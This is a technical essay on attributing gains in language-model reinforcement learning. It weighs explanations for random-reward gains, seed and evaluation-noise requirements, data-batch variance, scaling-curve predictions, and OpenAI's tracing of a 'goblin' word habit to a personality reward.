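This is a strong objection to calling the gain an improvement in reasoning. The gain still needs an explanation, because the prompt was the same before and after training and something in the training changed how the model responded to it. Comparing each model under its own best prompt would show how much of the gain remains. Several prompts led to similar scores after training, which suggests that a better starting prompt mostly reduces the measured gain.

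### Clipping and likely tokens

The average update is zero without clipping, so clipping is an obvious possible cause. Shao and colleagues set the clipping limit ε to 0.2 and made eight updates from each batch of answers. As in PPO, clipping can affect all of these updates except the first.

Coin-flip rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, and these pushes cancel out while the probability stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Clipping blocks further upward pushes above that range and further downward pushes below it, so the remaining pushes move the token back towards its old probability.

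Clipping can only pull likely tokens up. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to reach its upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never pulls it down. Clipping does pull down a token that starts at 0.02, as soon as its probability passes 0.024. On average, this should strengthen whatever the model already tended to write.

The same limit also lets likely tokens gain more probability in absolute terms. A token of probability 0.5 can rise by 0.10 before clipping stops it, while one of probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes a passage explaining that an algorithm called DAPO had already raised the upper limit to let unlikely tokens grow more. But both tokens can grow by 20% per batch, so the limit slows the growth of a rare habit but doesn't prevent it. At the maximum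 rate, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches.

Shao and colleagues tested this directly by training on coin-flip rewards without clipping. They did so in three ways, with several seeds each: switching clipping off in the code, enlarging the batch for each update so that there was only one update per set of answers, or reducing the number of answers to the same effect. On average, the model didn't improve meaningfully in any of the three cases, whereas runs with clipping improved consistently. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose with clipping and stayed about level without it.

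This is the best evidence for the clipping explanation, but each arm has a weakness. Two arms limited training to one update per set of answers, an eighth as many as in a clipped run. Their 650 steps therefore included only as many updates as about 81 steps of a clipped run, so they may not have trained for long enough. Switching clipping off in the code avoids this problem, but those runs were erratic, and some reached high scores anyway. Clipping evidently makes the gain more reliable, though a model can sometimes improve without it.

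Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future work, but they give clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

### Other algorithms on the same coin flips

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, don't use clipping and stay close to the true policy gradient, and performance stayed flat with both. Performance changed considerably with the other two, PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised the score on one seed and lowered it on another.

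They also built a toy problem with two actions that have the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, did not. Since this problem involves no language, mathematics or memorised text, the bias must come from the algorithm.

They blame the heuristics that PPO and GRPO add to the basic method. The toy result supports the clipping explanation, but GRPO also differs from RLOO in dividing by the standard deviation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of clipping. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) read this work as also attributing the reported gains partly to evaluation artefacts. The prompt and template results are the strongest evidence that such artefacts contributed.

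### Questions the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained the test questions and that random rewards merely helped the model recall the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often each model completed the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
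| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The first row is very hard to explain without contamination (test questions in the training data). Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's recall vanished on the two test sets from 2025.

The gains from random rewards follow a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 questions, Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points from coin-flip rewards and 15.3 from correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards produced changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points. These figures are rough because one question is worth 3.3 points.

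Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability.

They conclude that this rules out mathematical skill and leaves contamination as the explanation. That goes too far, because the problems in the clean test were a different kind of task as well as unfamiliar. Evaluating a long expression with fractions and powers is very different from solving a competition problem, and the habits that help with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed. A model that was only reciting answers would have failed those versions, although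 Qwen2.5-Math-7B may still have remembered the method.

### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen and colleagues challenged both leading explanations in December 2025. They calculated an upper bound on how much the upper clipping limit can change the learning signal from one answer. For small updates, the bound is at most

c₁η√L + c₂ηL√p,

where η is the step size, L the number of tokens in the answer and p the share of tokens that reach the limit. They argue that this is too little to provide a meaningful signal. In their account, clipping makes the model more confident, but confidence alone doesn't make it more accurate.

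The bound supports this less strongly than it seems to. With 16 answers per question, c₁ is about 9 divided by the smallest probability that the model gives to any token. Language models give many tokens extremely small probabilities, so the bound can be enormous, and the true bias could lie anywhere below it. The comparison with a normal learning signal is also irrelevant when the rewards are random, because the average unclipped update is then zero. Even a small bias is therefore the only consistent push on the model, and it can build up over hundreds of steps.

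Chen and colleagues present a more serious challenge. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, and conclude that neither clipping nor contamination can explain the gains. Their Llama results may differ from the earlier ones partly because they included distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers and may pick up its behaviour.

In their own explanation, rewarding answers by coin flip rewards some wrong answers and penalises some correct ones. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded, so it should suffer less damage. This helps to explain why strong models don't get worse, but by itself it doesn't explain why they would improve.

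### The same answers and coin flips for two models

By October 2026 the best evidence on that last explanation came from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text. Each version generated a set of answers. They then trained each version on each set with identical random rewards. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, with 16 runs per combination.

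| Answers from | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, the coin rewarded the same wrong answers, so their number can't explain why the later version gained more.

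Most of the average gain in the second row came from one run. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and the run that reached 80% accounts for 66.5 of those points. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. With the later version's answers, the gain was much more widespread, so the last two rows are better evidence that the starting model matters.

Mao and colleagues say that earlier accounts, including the clipping one, don't explain this difference between models. The result counts against the accuracy explanation, but a clipping bias would affect two models differently if they had different habits to strengthen. Contamination is harder to defend as a complete explanation, because the test problems were new.

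A second experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens and used a slightly later version of the model, which scored 20.5% before training. When the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 coin-flip runs reached 68.5%. With only random tokens in the prompt, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Neither condition contained a problem to solve, so the successful runs can't have learned from solved examples. The instruction presumably led the model to write something like a mathematical solution, and some runs happened to strengthen that tendency. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, because the instruction also specified how to write the final answer.

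Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to probe what a model could learn with further training, which they call its reachability. Neither correct nor random rewards helped versions of OLMo-2 from early in pretraining. Only correct rewards helped later versions, and both could help versions from the final stage. Two versions scored 3.5% before training with rewards, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%, so the starting score was a poor guide to what training could achieve.

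Reachability is defined as an expected score, but many of the striking results come from the best of many runs. Choosing the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, even if the reward didn't use them. The average score is therefore a safer measure of what random rewards can do.

*Mirage or Method?* points to a related factor, whether the model can already solve the task in at least one of k attempts. Two models with the same average score could differ on this measure. Gupta and Joshi still consider the cause of the random-reward gains an open question.

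### An experiment to separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that the gain will disappear under a different change.

| Explanation | Clipping off | New questions of the same kind | Best prompt for every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens likely habits | Average gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain may shrink |
| The model recalls test questions | No clear prediction | Gain disappears | Gain may shrink |
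| The starting prompt was poor | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Accurate models suffer less damage | Gain remains | Gain remains if the model answers them well | No clear prediction |

Only the first change requires more training. Researchers could train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards, with and without clipping, keeping eight updates per batch and the same learning rate in both arms. They could then test the original model and every trained one on MATH-500 and on versions of its problems with different numbers, using several prompts. Changing only the numbers would keep the type of problem the same, which the random arithmetic did not. A third arm that raised only the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, would show whether that limit is responsible.

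Clipping and memorisation may also work together, with clipping strengthening the model's existing tendency to recall memorised solutions. In that case, the gain would be largest with clipping on familiar questions, and removing clipping or using unfamiliar questions would reduce it. An experiment that varied both factors would reveal this interaction, but the studies so far have mostly changed one at a time.

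The number of seeds matters as much as the design. If one run in 16 makes a large jump, there is a 72% chance that a set of five runs will include no such jump. Researchers should also report every run's final score, not only the average.

### RLVR ablations without a random-reward arm

Suppose a team trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new reward and gains 20 points on MATH-500. Without a random-reward control, this is almost no evidence for the new reward, because random rewards gained 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that use very little supervision: rewarding the model's own majority answer and training on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

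Training with the correct reward gained 29.1 points over the untrained model but only 7.7 over training with coin-flip rewards. The second figure is the effect of marking answers correctly instead of randomly, with the rest of the training unchanged. The reward's content may still have produced more than 7.7 of the 29.1 points, since correct rewards might have produced much of the gain without any help from clipping. Correct rewards also changed the model in a different way from random ones, with the share of answers containing code rising at first and then falling as the model got better at reasoning in words.

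Coin-flip rewards are also an imperfectly matched control. Rewarding correct answers has no effect on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, but coin flips produce updates on nearly every question because 16 fair flips almost never all agree. A closer control would shuffle the true rewards within each group, so that if 4 of 16 answers were correct, 4 randomly chosen answers would get the reward. Each question would keep the same set of advantages, but they would no longer be linked to correctness.

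The random-reward arm needs as many seeds as the others, because its scores can rise or fall substantially from run to run. It also has to use the same model and test questions as the reward under study. If random rewards produce no gain on Llama, that doesn't show that a gain on Qwen came from the reward under study.

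## Attribution when few training runs are affordable, 2025 to 2026

The methods that researchers developed on simulated robots and Atari games depend on many training runs, which are hard to do with large language models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 16,000 GPU-hours for each of their main ablation runs on a model with 8 billion parameters. Detecting a difference of about one standard deviation requires 17 runs per arm, so comparing two arms at that rate would take 544,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 400,000 used in their entire study.

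The effects are also often small. Many papers claim gains of a few points on tests with a few dozen questions, but scores on these tests change by several points when the same model is retested. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that requires less compute than another training run.

### Tests with thirty questions

Evaluation noise is the easiest problem to fix because fixing it requires no retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each on three sets of maths problems, changing only the evaluation seed, which controls how a model samples its answers. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. These sets have 30 and 40 questions, so one question changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points respectively.

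The researchers call their figures of 5 to 15 points standard deviations, but the figures are probably ranges. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points, and most of the standard deviations the researchers report elsewhere for AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points.

Changing the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next token, also moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on five computer clusters moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Testing two arms on different machines therefore adds a confound after training has finished.

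Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend testing each model at least ten times on small question sets. They then re-tested published models under standard conditions. The table shows some of these models. Other teams had trained them with reinforcement learning, starting from R1-Distill, a small model trained on a larger model's answers. The number after ± is the standard deviation across ten tests for AIME and three for MATH-500.

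| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, and that FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 didn't carry over significantly to AIME 2025. Their figures show a less clear difference between the two models. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, about 2.3 standard errors, and did as well as DeepScaleR on MATH-500.

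They also point out that the improved averages fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual test scores, and take this as a sign that the methods don't beat it. This comparison is too harsh because an average of ten tests varies much less than a single test does. A real gain can easily lie inside that range.

In the re-evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with random rewards, scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, again well above Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4%. Three versions trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. All three gained on AIME 2024, one by 10 points, but their AIME 2025 scores changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe this as overfitting, but contamination of the pretraining data would produce the same pattern.

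Each of these models came from a single training run, so the re-evaluation doesn't show how a second run would turn out. It also doesn't show which part of the training produced the gain.

### Ninety-nine runs for two points

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book from July, Verma (2026) applied the usual power formula to language models. Verma's scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. At that spread, detecting a true gain of 5 points takes about 16 runs per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Verma therefore considers a 2-point gain from one run per arm anecdotal, and says the same of most of the book's own small gains.

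The formula requires the spread between complete runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error from a limited number of questions. Some of the spread between runs may still be evaluation noise. When a model is tested once on AIME 2024, its score has a standard deviation of about 5 points even if training always produces identical weights. Averaging 16 tests reduces that to little more than 1 point and takes far less compute than 16 training runs.

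Some training procedures also vary much less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three runs in each of three arms for models that learn to write code. The standard deviation of the pass rate was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 6 runs per arm instead of 99. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, but pooling the smaller model's three arms gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2 points, still well below Verma's 5.

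In the same experiment, a measure of behaviour varied more than the score. In one arm with the larger model, 17.3% of programs failed by exceeding their resource limits, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. A researcher who bases the number of runs on the score alone could therefore have too few runs to explain a behaviour.

Many papers have fewer than three runs. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) repeats one training setup once, and the two runs differ by 4.0 points on one test and by at most 2.1 on the rest. With only two runs, the estimate of the spread is very uncertain, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 32 times the estimate.

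Researchers can also try to reduce the spread of results between runs. Verma found that training with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of ordinary 16-bit training, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. Verifying such a reduction takes many runs, because with only three per arm, two equally variable procedures will appear to differ threefold in standard deviation about 20% of the time. The result of a 4-bit experiment may also not hold for 16-bit training.

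Testing on too few questions can mislead just as too few training runs can. Verma chose one version of a search agent partly because it scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, but it then scored 55.6% on 500. Two evaluations of that larger size still disagreed, giving the agent overall scores of 30.8% and about 23.1%, and Verma leaves the conflict unresolved.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how a single run per arm can suggest that the reward affected behaviour. The paper describes training a model to decide when an assistant should interrupt a group conversation. One version earned a reward for correct decisions, and the other also earned a bonus when its decision depended on its written reasoning. With the bonus, the model interrupted in 25.4% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 32.9% without it, but missed 47.4% of the moments when it should have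 spoken, compared with 39.5%.

The last two percentages are weak evidence that the bonus made the model more cautious, because they appear to correspond to 18 and 15 missed moments out of 38. When Mendi and Bent repeated one of the rewards with new seeds, the gap in overall score (0.549 against 0.520) was within the normal variation between runs, and they declined to rank the two rewards.

Smaller models make more runs practical, but the same number of seeds may be enough for one question and not for another. In the random-reward study by Mao and colleagues, 32 seeds were plenty to show that prompts containing a maths instruction changed scores more than prompts of random tokens. The absolute change averaged 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it, and was larger with the instruction for every seed. The evidence that the instruction made large gains more likely was weaker, since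 gains above 10 points occurred in 4 runs with it and none without it (p = 0.125).

### The training data as a source of luck

Repeating a run with new seeds may not fully show how much a result depends on chance, because the training data also depend partly on chance. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured this for Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites by choosing where to click or what to type from screenshots.

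Holo3 made recurring errors on copies of real websites. On a copy of the marketplace Fiverr, for example, it sometimes placed the right order and then kept clicking. The researchers had a second AI model recommend the correct action for each screen, and trained Holo3 to take it. They measured the share of test screens on which Holo3 took the recommended action.

For each of three errors, they collected three batches of training data and trained with the same eight seeds on every batch. The table shows the components of the variation in the final measure as standard deviations.

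| Source of variation | Stopping after an order | Clicking the right form field | Clicking a search filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Training seed | 0.07 | 0.065 | 0.12 |
| Other differences between runs | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Choice of test screens | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Repeating the same test | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Average score | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

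Squaring the standard deviations gives each source's share of the variance. On the search filter, the hardest task, the data batch accounts for 48% and the seed for 10%.

The seed's small share measures only whether a seed that does well on one batch also does well on the others. If a seed helps with one batch and hurts with another, the difference counts under "other differences between runs", together with the effects of inexact GPU arithmetic. Retraining on the same batch with a new seed would involve both kinds of variation, with a combined standard deviation of √(0.12² + 0.22²) = 0.25, almost as large as the effect of the batch. The estimate for the batch is rough because it comes from only three batches.

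The split still has a practical use. On the search filter, eight runs on one batch leave the average with a standard deviation of

√(0.26² + 0.25²/8) = 0.27,

while one run on each of eight batches gives

√((0.26² + 0.25²)/8) = 0.13,

ignoring the choice of test screens. Collecting new data for each run therefore halves the uncertainty without adding any runs. An experimenter who compares two rewards on the same batch cancels out any effect that the batch has on both arms, but the conclusion may apply only to that batch.

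Sahu and Pandey had made two such mistakes themselves. An early draft reported that training could not teach Holo3 to click the search filter, because Holo3 had clicked it on none of 14 screens. In five later runs, it clicked the filter on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. They also withdrew a curve that showed steady improvement from 0.47 to 0.82 with more training examples. With three batches of data, the averages fell and then rose again.

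On that task, the runs fell into two groups, with scores around 0.09 and 0.80. The number of runs in each group describes these results better than the interquartile mean of 0.56 that Sahu and Pandey report. Three of the ten runs failed, scoring below 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the failure rate.

They also estimate how often a comparison with one run per arm would point in the wrong direction. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a true gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss 33% to 44% of the time. They took the 7.7 points from another team's study of phone-operating agents but didn't measure how much those agents varied between runs, so the calculation is a warning about single-run comparisons in general and doesn't cast doubt on that result.

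A very large effect needs far fewer runs. The researchers switched off each part of Holo3's training in turn to find out which part taught it to stop after an order. When trained with the reward alone, the model never chose the stop action on the test screens in any of three runs. When trained only to imitate the recommended action, it stopped on every test screen in all three runs. With both, it stopped on 97% of the screens over five runs. The untrained model never stopped.

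These four arms form a complete factorial design, and the difference between 0% and 100% is too large and consistent to attribute to random seeds. It was also predictable, because the untrained model never tried the stop action on any of the 15 screens the researchers checked, and a reward can't strengthen an action that never occurs.

Their test of complete tasks is weaker evidence. On a copy of LinkedIn, the retrained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the original in none of 15 (p = 0.006). The researchers added attempts after seeing an early effect, which makes the p-value too low. The attempts also appear to be repeated tests of one trained agent, so they don't show how often the training would work if repeated.

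### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Short runs would make ablations cheaper if they reliably predicted the results of long ones. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to each run,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where R(C) is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C GPU-hours and R₀ is its starting score. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

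An invented example shows why a curve can be more informative than a single score. Two methods start at 0.20 with B = 1.5. One has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,500 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.62 and takes 4,000. The method with the lower ceiling leads by 0.38 to 0.31 after 2,000 GPU-hours but trails by 0.49 to 0.57 after 16,000. An ablation that compared scores at 2,000 GPU-hours would therefore have favoured the method with the lower ceiling.

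For the team's own recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. In their removal study, the team fitted each curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it against the next 8,000. They measured progress on 1,000 held-out problems, generating 16 answers to each, which keeps evaluation noise low.

The ablations also show that a component's measured effect can depend on whether it is added to the baseline or removed from the finished recipe. Adding more precise 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) in the model's last layer to the baseline raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling. Similarly, a loss function called CISPO clearly beat the baseline's loss in the initial comparison, but switching back to the older loss in the finished recipe left a similar ceiling and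 mainly slowed learning, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77.

FP32 and CISPO may be partial substitutes, since Khatri and colleagues say that the extra precision helps most with older losses like the one CISPO replaced. They had already trained the full recipe, a version without FP32 and a version without CISPO. One more run without either, at 16,000 GPU-hours, would have completed a factorial design and let them estimate the interaction.

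The ScaleRL study trained its recipe three times and adopted a margin of ±0.02 on the ceiling for judging whether two curves differ. The 0.09 gain from FP32 far exceeds this margin, while most of the removals made little difference to the ceiling. But the range of three runs contains only half of future runs on average, and a less stable recipe may vary more than ScaleRL does. A curve fitted to one run shows that the run progresses smoothly, but not that a second run would follow the same curve.

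The ceiling is also hard to estimate from short runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid curve with a simpler one that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed data with an average R² above 0.99. The simpler curve has no ceiling, so a close fit is not evidence that a ceiling exists or of where it lies. Predictions were reliable up to twice the observed compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The sigmoid's plateau usually appeared only late in training, after more compute than most research budgets allow.

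A curve that accurately predicts scores on one set of problems may not predict performance on others. Khatri and colleagues took their held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, and they say their method doesn't fully address performance on other tests. With small batches, scores on the held-out problems kept improving while scores on separate tests stagnated. A smooth curve also can't predict a collapse in training, and the team kept its early ablations to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some choices became unstable beyond that point.

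To answer questions about behaviour, the method would need measurements of that behaviour from early in the run, so it cannot be used for behaviours that nobody thought to measure until the model was in use.

### A model that mentioned goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality.

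The evidence came from records of training and use. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it mentioned the word about 78 times as often per response as other responses did ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)).

The investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers that contained them. Finally, they tracked mentions during training. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

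It also found many creature words in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It suggests a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common, some of the model's answers become training examples for later stages, and these examples make the words more common still.

### How far the records support the explanation

The concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses is mainly evidence about the prompt. The prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which could lead it to mention goblins without any special reward. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI could separate these causes without any training by giving the same model the same user messages with and without the prompt, and repeating the test with a version saved before the Nerdy training.

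The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March has the same limitation. If all Nerdy responses had instead mentioned goblins at the rate found elsewhere, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, whether or not the reward had helped create the habit.

The reward comparison is much stronger, because it measures something that acts directly on the model. A reward that favours answers with goblins will tend to make goblins more common, whether the word itself earned the higher score or merely appeared in more playful answers. If the reward had no tendency either way, it should have favoured each kind of answer in about half of the datasets. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21), and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 3% of the time if the datasets were independent.

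Two gaps remain. The investigators chose this reward because it stood out from the others, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, not the size of the advantage. A tiny advantage might have had little effect compared with everything else in training.

The hardest evidence to interpret is that creature mentions rose by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Answers without the prompt didn't receive the reward, so they would normally serve as a comparison group. When treated and untreated groups change by the same proportion, researchers usually infer that something else affected both, which here could be another reward or creature words in the shared training data. But the same pattern would also appear if the habit spread from answers with the prompt to those without it, which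 is OpenAI's explanation. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if the records showed that mentions without the prompt began to rise only after the Nerdy reward came into use, or rose faster in training runs with more Nerdy examples.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. This is consistent with the proposed feedback loop, but also with a habit that came mostly from the fine-tuning examples, however the words got into them.

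The reward very likely increased creature words in Nerdy answers, because investigators found that it favoured them, and training reinforces what the reward favours. The reward plausibly contributed to the habit elsewhere too, but the records don't show how much it contributed or whether the habit would have spread without it. Experiments with random rewards have shown that training can strengthen an existing habit even when the reward doesn't favour it, so an increase during training isn't enough to identify the cause.

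### The missing comparison

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed its reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, which had started training before the investigators found the cause, it added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. These were sensible fixes, but OpenAI's post doesn't report a model retrained with only the Nerdy reward removed. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, it will be unclear which change was responsible.

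A direct test would start from a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy training and continue training with and without the reward, keeping the data and everything else the same. It would then count mentions of creatures in answers to a fixed set of ordinary questions, asked without the Nerdy prompt. Testing all four combinations of the reward and the data filter, each on or off, would show whether the feedback loop needs both.

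Deleting the Nerdy reward would also change the total size of the rewards and might make the model less playful in general. A closer control would keep the reward but correct its scores so that, among answers to the same task, those with creature words no longer scored higher on average.

This experiment would need fewer runs than most comparisons of test scores. The company could count mentions in many thousands of answers, so evaluation noise would be small, and the effect should be large if the explanation is right. If the reward doubled the rate of mentions, and the rate varied by about 20% between runs, three runs per arm would detect the effect more than 80% of the time. The runs could be short continuations of training or use a smaller model, but a negative result might then only mean that the habit needs more training or a larger model to spread.
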